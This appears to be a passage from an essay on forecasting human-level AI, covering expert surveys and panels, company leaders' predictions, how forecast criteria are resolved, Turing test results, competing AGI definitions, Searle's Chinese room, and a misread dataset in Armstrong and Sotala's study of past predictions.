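The date when a group's average probability reaches 50 percent is not the same as the median respondent's date. Suppose three people each think the chance is the same every year, and their 50 percent dates are 10, 30 and 1,000 years away. The median of these dates is 30 years and the mean is about 347. If we average the probabilities instead, the group reaches 50 percent after about 36 years. Without the third person, it would get there about 19 years sooner, after about 17 years. Moving the third date from 1,000 years away to a million would add less than two years, because a probability can't fall below zero. Averaging probabilities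 is a sensible compromise between ignoring extreme opinions and letting them determine the result.

People asked for the probability of arrival by fixed years tend to imply later dates than people asked for the years when that probability will reach fixed levels, although both groups are describing how the probability changes over time. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers, so the published date depends partly on how many people answered each version of the question.

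### Every task or every occupation

Other respondents gave very different answers when asked about the "full automation of labor", which happens when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent date for every task | 50 percent date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | About 2061 | About 2138 |
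| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what could stop them from doing every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it was 69 to 104 years later. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers would buy.

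One possible explanation for the gap is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody who reads "every task" and thinks of a list of benchmarks. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole gap.

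A larger survey wouldn't fix this, whatever the cause. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but if a wording pushes nearly everyone the same way, the average of 2,778 responses will be off in that direction too. The difference between the answers to the two questions is also much larger than the changes between surveys that attract attention.

The forecast date for machines to be able to do every task hardly moved in the six years after 2016. It was also 2060 in the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used a slightly weaker definition. Among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the date moved 13 years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that the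 date for machines to be able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier in the same period.

The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply by 2027. Reporting only the 2047 date omits this chance of a very early arrival.

### Expert panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month in a project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The project (LEAP) began in June 2025 with 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom qualified through outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments about world politics. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing.

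Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker.

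These dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Panellists had first estimated the chance of this, with a median of 80 percent. On that assumption, they gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall chance by then is about half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. They gave a 75 percent chance before 2065 on the same assumption, so their overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, several years later than the headline date. This calculation is only approximate because the medians may come from different people.

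The superforecasters have changed their views the most. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, they gave about a 20 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, while the experts gave about 45 percent. By 2026 the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts'.

In its first wave, LEAP asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why this is wrong. Someone who is sure that 60 percent of the panel will choose "moderate" and 40 percent "rapid" would answer 40 percent for "rapid", while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute corrected its report, and a commenter on its *Introducing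 LEAP* thanked it for doing so. The AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts within three weeks. METR, a research group, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. In April 2026, the best system could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

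Yet opinions about the long run changed slowly. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, for ratings on a ten-point scale of how important AI would be by 2040. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about three-quarters gave a second rating within a point of their first.

People who follow AI closely and volunteer their forecasts give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median date in an open survey from 2025 was 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, had a median of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, according to the forum post about LEAP. Housework is only one physical skill among many, but most people would have expected robots to learn it late.

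### The laboratories' own dates

The earliest dates come from the people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive by 2026 or 2027. In December 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg has favoured 2028 since 2011.

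Leaders of AI companies have an obvious interest in early dates, which attract investors and staff. Selection also favors early dates, even if everyone is honest, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to start a company to build it. But these leaders see new systems months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and that the truth may be only a few years later than they say. That seems a fair way to treat their forecasts. However, the forecasts of Amodei, Musk and Hassabis are not independent, since the three compete for the same money and watch the same results.

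### Who answers, and what their agreement is worth

Selection affects surveys as well. A survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 had a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that of its 170 respondents, whom newspapers could reasonably call AI experts, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were on a list of the field's 100 most cited authors. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than most, and the conference attendees did give the earliest dates in that survey.

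The open survey of 2025 had a similar bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes its typical respondent, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expects human-level machines by 2040 and thinks the consequences could be terrible. The AI Impacts surveys are less biased in this way because they start from lists of published authors. But four out of five people contacted in 2016 didn't reply, and people who are good at training neural networks aren't necessarily good at predicting what will happen in the 2040s.

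Differences in definition can't explain all the disagreement between groups. LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. The machines in the AI Impacts surveys have to do every task, including physical work such as plumbing, for less money than a person. LEAP's AGI should therefore arrive first, but the AI Impacts respondents put their machines in 2047, and the LEAP experts, answering after three more years of rapid progress, put AGI in 2050.

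Agreement within a group is also easy to overrate. When thousands of researchers moved their dates 13 years earlier between two surveys, most had seen the same few products and read the same arguments, so their revisions were not independent. Their answers are good evidence of what the profession currently believes, and a government that planned as if human-level AI were impossible before 2100 would be ignoring nearly everyone who studies it. But the answers are much weaker evidence that it will arrive in a particular decade.

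Agreement on a date would be stronger evidence if the experts had reached it from different premises. One might expect 2050 because robots will be slow to improve, and another because companies will run out of money for chips. If either obstacle disappeared, only one of them would have to change the date. Gordon and Helmer regretted in 1964 that they hadn't pressed their panellists harder for reasons. LEAP's panellists wrote more than 460,000 words explaining theirs in the first three waves, so it should now be possible to find out which of them agree on the reasons as well as the year.

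## Deciding whether the predicted thing exists

Deciding whether a forecast was right requires a criterion for what has to happen, evidence about what did happen, and someone to judge whether the evidence meets the criterion.

Some forecasts are easy to check. Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy lists a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The criterion is a number that observatories measure continuously and anyone can look up. The concentration was about 370 parts per million in 2000 and reached 380 about five years later, so the forecast was wrong, but not by much.

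Muehlhauser cites Gordon and Helmer's 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 as an example of a vague forecast. He asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true with Deep Blue in 1997. If the machine has to understand a printed IQ test and score above 150, as in the panel's own question, the forecast was false. Gordon and Helmer didn't specify which they meant, so a reader in 2000 could have defended either answer.

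A precise criterion is no use without evidence, and the evidence can be unclear even for population, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who tried to check it for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

When the criterion is vague, a forecaster can name a judge who will later decide whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser thinks this could work for almost any forecast, though it would often be prohibitively expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute has used cheap versions, asking whether Nick Bostrom, or most of a panel, would say that AGI existed. Such questions are easy to resolve, but they are partly about how people will use the term "AGI".

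It is usually hard to decide whether artificial life exists because people disagree about what counts as artificial or alive. Watching a cell with a synthetic genome grow and divide won't settle whether it counts as artificial, or whether a computer virus is alive. If the definition of life requires open-ended evolution, the evidence is also inadequate, because no experiment can run long enough to show that new forms will never stop appearing. People also disagree about what counts as a mind, and they don't know what evidence to collect to decide whether something is conscious.

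### Turing's fifty years

Turing wrote that if the meaning of "think" depended on common usage, we would find out whether machines can think by taking a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. To avoid arguing about words, he replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which.

Turing predicted that in about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so a perfect imitation would lower the figure to 50 percent. Turing was therefore predicting only a fairly good imitation, which would fool interrogators at least 30 percent of the time.

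He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The way to test this prediction would be a Gallup poll.

The prediction about the game was false in 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, offered a silver medal for one that could pass as human in text. No program had won the medal by 2000, or even by September 2021, when the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had convinced 33 percent of its judges, just over Turing's 30 percent. But judges could attribute the program's poor English and gaps in knowledge to the boy's age and nationality.

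Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much better test. They registered their plan in advance and recruited two groups, students at their university and paid participants from online studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, on a split screen, and then picked the human. To check whether interrogators were only guessing, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which guessers would pick as the human about half the time.

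Some of the language models also received a "persona" prompt, which told them what sort of person to pretend to be and how to write. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* gives the results:

| Program | Interrogators who picked it as the human | Interrogators who identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 44% |
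| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Both newer models met Turing's 70 percent limit even without a persona, although by margins small enough that chance might explain them. They met the stricter standard, that interrogators should do no better than guessing, only with a persona. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual person. The models could still pass as human in a version of the test with 15-minute conversations.

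So Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. "About fifty years" has some give in it, but not that much.

It is less clear what the result shows about thinking. Bergen points out that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew, and he thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The results in the table support him. GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can do little more than turn a person's statements into questions, yet interrogators picked ELIZA as the human slightly more often. A test that ranks those two about equally is a poor measure of intelligence, whatever it shows about conversation.

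The models also needed instructions on how to seem human. This is weaker evidence against them than it looks, since a person asked to pass as a surgeon would want instructions too.

### Forecasting sites and their fine print

People who run forecasting sites have to write criteria that strangers can apply years later. In 2026 Metaculus had two open questions about when general AI would arrive, with median dates of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Much of the gap comes from the criteria, since the "general" system must, among other things, be able to direct a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

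The weaker version requires a system to do four things: pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal, work out what pronouns refer to in sentences designed to be tricky, do well on the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn an old Atari video game. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He judged that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

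But those are three different models, and the Metaculus question requires a single system. That rule is sensible because a collection of programs that can each do one thing is what people meant by narrow AI, although a newer model can usually do what older ones did.

A forecast may also be impossible to judge if its criterion depends on an institution that stops operating. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, and in 2025 Metaculus resolved its question about the contest's silver medal as "Ambiguous".

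Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a site where people trade predictions, resolves to the year an AI system exists that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test. One trader objected that nobody may ever run the test, and that companies build their models not to pass as human. So a machine could meet the criterion for years without producing any evidence of it. The market refers traders to suitable rules in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a machine will pass by 2029. The judges in that bet interview each candidate for two hours. Jones and Bergen's trials are also called Turing tests, but they don't settle the bet.

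Questions about what people say are far easier to resolve. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and resolved the question "No". A year later, even a question like that would have been difficult. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." It isn't obvious whether a president's statement of personal belief counts as a claim by the company.

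### Definitions of human-level AI in 2025 and 2026

Brockman gave no definition or test, and neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, when he said that AGI had arrived. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal announcement, he replied that the word was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. The agreement used to attach consequences to the arrival of AGI, but the companies have since replaced that clause with fixed dates. They apparently found dates easier to use than a criterion for AGI, even though they had a strong incentive to write a workable one.

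Hendrycks, Song and colleagues try to define AGI more exactly in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They divide intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and measure them by adapting tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The score is easy to track but can mislead, because a machine with no long-term memory could reach 90 percent and still be useless for any job that requires remembering the previous week.

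According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg prefers a scale that runs from "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, to "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that. To test for minimal AGI, he would start with a large set of tasks and then give a team of people months to look for some ordinary thing the machine can't do. This design is good because the developers can't train for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The judge still has to decide how many failures to allow, since people also fail at some ordinary tasks.

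His co-founder Demis Hassabis has a harder test in mind, one that hardly any human would pass. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity. So Legg and Hassabis give similar dates but are partly forecasting different things.

The boldest position is that human-level AI is already here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, say the evidence is clear and begin with GPT-4.5's 73 percent. They don't rely on that test alone. As Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, they look at three levels of evidence:

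1. At the Turing-test level, a system can hold an adequate conversation and has basic literacy.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves problems that take a PhD in several fields.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because almost no people reach it either, and nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence.

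That last point is a strong argument against the Einstein Test as a minimum standard. But critics answer that "human-level intelligence" covers many loosely related abilities, so a machine can be far above people in some and below them in others. The levels are also ordered by how hard they are for people, and that order may not hold for machines. A person who wins a mathematics olympiad can learn to run a small shop, but 虎嗅网 reports that a shop in San Francisco run by an AI fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in four months.

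Other critics object to how the machines learn. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, says in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. This may be a good reason to expect better designs, but it doesn't help decide whether a forecast of what machines will be able to do has come true.

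In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the concept of artificial general intelligence because they doubt that even people are general. They may be right, since evolution shaped human brains for a fairly narrow way of life. A forecaster can avoid this objection by listing human jobs or tasks without calling them general.

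Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, compares AGI to a cloud to explain why the differences between its definitions now matter. From far away a cloud looks like a single place, so a rough idea of AGI was enough in the early 2000s, when programs sorted post or caught credit card fraud. Today's systems are inside the cloud, where they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a child to that of a graduate, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but they improved very unevenly. Toner recommends forecasting specific milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

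### GPT-6 Astra under several definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because many people have already given a verdict on it. The most careful evaluation is *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, a foundation that defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games first, to show how many moves a person needs.

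Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With that software, at its highest setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

Both scores are real, but they measure different things. ARC Prize believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games with only its notes. One could reply that people keep their train of thought between moves, so it is unfair to take the model's away. If a forecaster had predicted "scores 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the software, people would now disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

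Here is how Astra fares under some of the definitions discussed so far:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 prediction | Interrogators identify it at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes | Almost certainly met, since GPT-4.5 met it |
| Chen and colleagues | Adequate conversation and expert problem solving | Met |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes all four tests | Not established |
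| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Met within a set of small games, unproven elsewhere |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Undecided until people have searched hard for failures |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | Finds general relativity from the physics of 1911 | Can't take the test, because its training included the answer |
| Muehlhauser's 2016 definition | Matches the median worker in 95 percent of occupations | Not met, since many occupations need a capable body |

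Some of these verdicts would change if the systems had to be reliable, but most definitions of AGI don't include a required success rate. According to 虎嗅网, the length of time Astra could work independently fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent. It would be shorter still for an employer who needs good work nearly every time.

Which system is being judged also matters. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, rightly warns against crediting Astra with the combined achievements of OpenAI's systems.

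The evidence used to judge a forecast can change. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch announcement changed after publication. The listed rate of made-up answers for Astra went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent within a day and later back to 4.2. A judge who relied on the company's page would have needed to record when they read it.

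Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that there is no single test for AGI and probably never will be. That seems right, but anyone who picked one row of the table in advance and wrote it out in full could still find out whether their own forecast came true.

### The Chinese room

All of those definitions are about behaviour, but some people mean something else by a thinking machine. In 1980, John Searle published the best-known argument that behaviour isn't enough.

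Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives, and it is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does the same thing, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

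He later set out the argument in steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The first step is mostly a definition, although a running program is also a physical process in a machine, with causes and effects that a rulebook on a shelf doesn't have. Few people dispute the second step. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which the room is meant to make believable.

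The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents say that there could be a second mind in his head that does understand it, and that Searle wouldn't necessarily know about it. Both replies sound far-fetched, Searle's because the rulebook he would have to memorise would probably run to billions of pages.

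Another objection is that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, so a robot with cameras and hands could understand what a program alone can't. Searle replies that the camera signals would reach him as more symbols, and that he could be steering the robot without knowing it.

A third group of critics supposes that the program simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining a man operating a huge network of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between neurons, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If he is right, a whole brain emulation could remember its owner's childhood and pass every test in the roadmap without having a mind. But the same reasoning seems to apply to brains. No single neuron understands Chinese, and anyone who looked only at neurons passing signals might conclude that the brain doesn't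 understand it either.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third step with an analogy. Suppose somebody in the nineteenth century waved a magnet in a dark room, saw no light, and concluded that light couldn't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet did produce electromagnetic waves, but it moved far too slowly for them to be visible. Picturing a man shuffling paper may similarly mislead us about a system that does trillions of operations a second.

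So the third step rests on an intuition about a situation nobody has ever been in. That is weak support for a claim about every possible program, though none of this proves that a program can understand.

Searle's argument counts against minds that consist of software, but his conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He thought that brains were machines and that people might build other machines with the same causal powers. A forecaster who agrees with him can therefore still expect an artificial mind grown from neurons in a laboratory.

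### A conscious machine that nobody can confirm

Turing had considered a similar objection, that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. He answered that the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. Rather than argue about it, we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he suggested treating machines the same way.

The convention works among people because they have similar bodies and brains, and each knows from their own case what it is like to have such a brain. Putnam could take it for granted that an octopus feels pain because animals share some of that biology, but machines share very little of it.

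Suppose someone predicts a conscious machine by 2040, and a company presents a candidate that year. A judge can question the machine for as long as they like and look at every number inside it.

A judge learns little from a machine's claim to be conscious, because the machine was trained on millions of descriptions of feelings written by people and could produce one whether or not it felt anything. A denial is also weak evidence, since the developers may have trained the machine to give one.

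The judge could instead examine how the machine works, but would need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Software could be organised in that way, so the machine might be conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its leading supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. The two theories can therefore imply opposite conclusions about the same machine, even when the judge knows everything about how it works.

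The forecaster could arrange for a panel to vote in 2040 on whether the prediction had come true. The vote would settle a bet, but it would show only what the panel believed. Nobody could say whether the panel was right, even with the machine there to examine.

The same problem affects AGI, because people often use the term loosely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose experiments with random programs produced self-copying code, tells Musser that many people who talk about AGI are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. People who use the term that way will not be persuaded by his own view that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything.

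### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers have complained for decades that critics set a test, watch a machine pass it, and then say the test never mattered. Chen and colleagues call a hypothesis "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" if critics revise it after every success to predict failure at something slightly harder.

This is sometimes fair. No result could refute a critic who expects, as Dreyfus did, that some game will always be beyond machines, and who names another game each time a machine wins.

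But people also revise tests because the old ones turned out to measure the wrong thing. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. It also makes sense to stop relying on the five-minute Turing test, now that ELIZA has done slightly better at it than GPT-4o. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a replacement in which a judge sets several days of work on a computer, and the machine has to do it as well as a skilled person.

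A revision is easier to judge if we know when it was announced. ARC Prize said when it launched its games that a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, so it did not invent this caveat in response to Astra. It also admits that it was wrong to expect machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game, since Astra needed fewer.

Someone who revises the test should also be able to name something that the old test was supposed to predict and that the machine still can't do. One such reason is "It can't run a shop", which people can check again next year. "It doesn't really understand" may be true, but no future test result could show that it had become false.

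People can also make the criteria for a prediction easier to meet. The 1964 panel started with computers as the most significant intelligence on earth and ended with a printed IQ test. A company that has promised AGI benefits from a definition loose enough for its latest product to meet, and a critic who has called AGI impossible benefits from one too strict for any product.

虎嗅网 argues that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a real one would end the argument. That might hold for a machine that could do every job, but not for the weaker definitions, since people can argue indefinitely about a machine that meets some of them and not others. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls current systems impressively general but not yet AGI. He adds that only about 70 percent of people at the largest AI conference seemed to know what the letters stood for.

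It is fairest to resolve a forecast under its original criterion before writing a new one. Simon's chess forecast had failed by the end of 1967, and a machine did beat the champion thirty years later. Both verdicts stand even though success at chess turned out to be weak evidence of other kinds of thinking.

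## What collections of past predictions can show

We learn little about forecasters in general from one failed forecast, such as Simon's about chess. Researchers have therefore collected old predictions about AI to check, for example, whether experts' predictions differ from amateurs' and whether everyone puts AI the same distance into the future. The most cited analysis is the 2012 paper in which Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind from insight, but its best-known finding turned out to be a mistake.

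### How 257 predictions became 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used "prediction" broadly, to cover scenarios (cheap human-level AI will cause mass unemployment), plans (people can build an AI by scanning a brain) and general claims about the field (AI needs a new theory of knowledge), as well as dates. Only 95 of the 257 gave a time for human-level AI.

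Armstrong and Sotala also classified predictions by how the forecaster had reached them:

| Method | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|
| Causal model | Known causes, from which the forecaster works out what will happen |
| Non-causal model | A trend, such as Moore's law, that the forecaster extends without explaining it |
| Outside view | Similar cases, on the assumption that AI will follow the same pattern |
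| Philosophical argument | Reasoning about what machines can be, such as Taube's use of Gödel's theorem |
| Expert authority | The judgement of someone who knows the field |
| Non-expert authority | The judgement of someone who doesn't, such as a journalist or a historian |

Many forecasters mix these methods. Kurzweil put biological evolution and computing in the same class, built a causal model on that basis and used Moore's law as an input. His own expertise was the main evidence that the model was accurate.

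A reader can test a model by changing its inputs, but can do little with an expert's bare judgement except ask whether experts are usually good at this kind of task. Armstrong and Sotala doubted that they are. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when similar problems recur and they soon learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI is judging a unique event and gets no feedback. Of the ten conditions Armstrong and Sotala listed, the only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors.

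Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year:

1. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
2. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he took that year.
3. If the source was a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
4. If the forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

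These rules discard a lot of information. They reduce I. J. Good's 1959 forecast to "1980", although it gave a range from 1972 to 1989 and applied only if somebody built the machine within a century.

The midpoint rule can also assign dates decades apart to people who agree, because it halves "within 100 years" but not "in about 100 years". AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* therefore records the year from which a forecaster's statement implies that AI is more likely than not. This rule can mislead too, since a statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as "3000". On the same edited data, the median date was 2030 under Armstrong's midpoint rule and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule.

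### What Armstrong and Sotala concluded

Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 forecasts "expert" and 33 "non-expert". Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of the expert forecasts and 13 of the non-expert ones. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and a graph of 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like both. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the forecasts, and that people should be much less certain about any date for AI.

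They also found that experts' forecasts often differed by fifty years. This is the paper's most secure result, because if two people give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever the machine arrives. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts this point about individuals but adds that the forecasts might still be informative when combined.

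### The misread column

In a 2016 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace explained what had gone wrong. She noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. The column recording the method behind each prediction had "expert authority" in 62 rows, exactly the number of experts in the paper, and other entries in the remaining 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Sotala thought they must have misread this column as separating experts from non-experts.

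AI researchers had therefore counted as experts when they offered a bare opinion and as non-experts when they gave an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote *Life*'s article about Shakey, counted as an expert, perhaps because he had quoted experts.

Grace saw only about ten obviously misplaced entries, apart from other problems, so the labels weren't random. But she didn't think the labels were good enough to support any conclusion about experts. The two graphs instead show that forecasts based on expert authority resemble forecasts based on something else. This is less surprising, because the same person may explain a date in one interview and simply state it in another.

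Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by what they worked on. "AGI researchers" work specifically on general AI, and "other AI researchers" work elsewhere in the field.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
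| All groups | 36% | 22% |

People outside the field expected AI much later than people in it did. But the collection's forecasts since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and everyone else, so one person can change some of the percentages a good deal.

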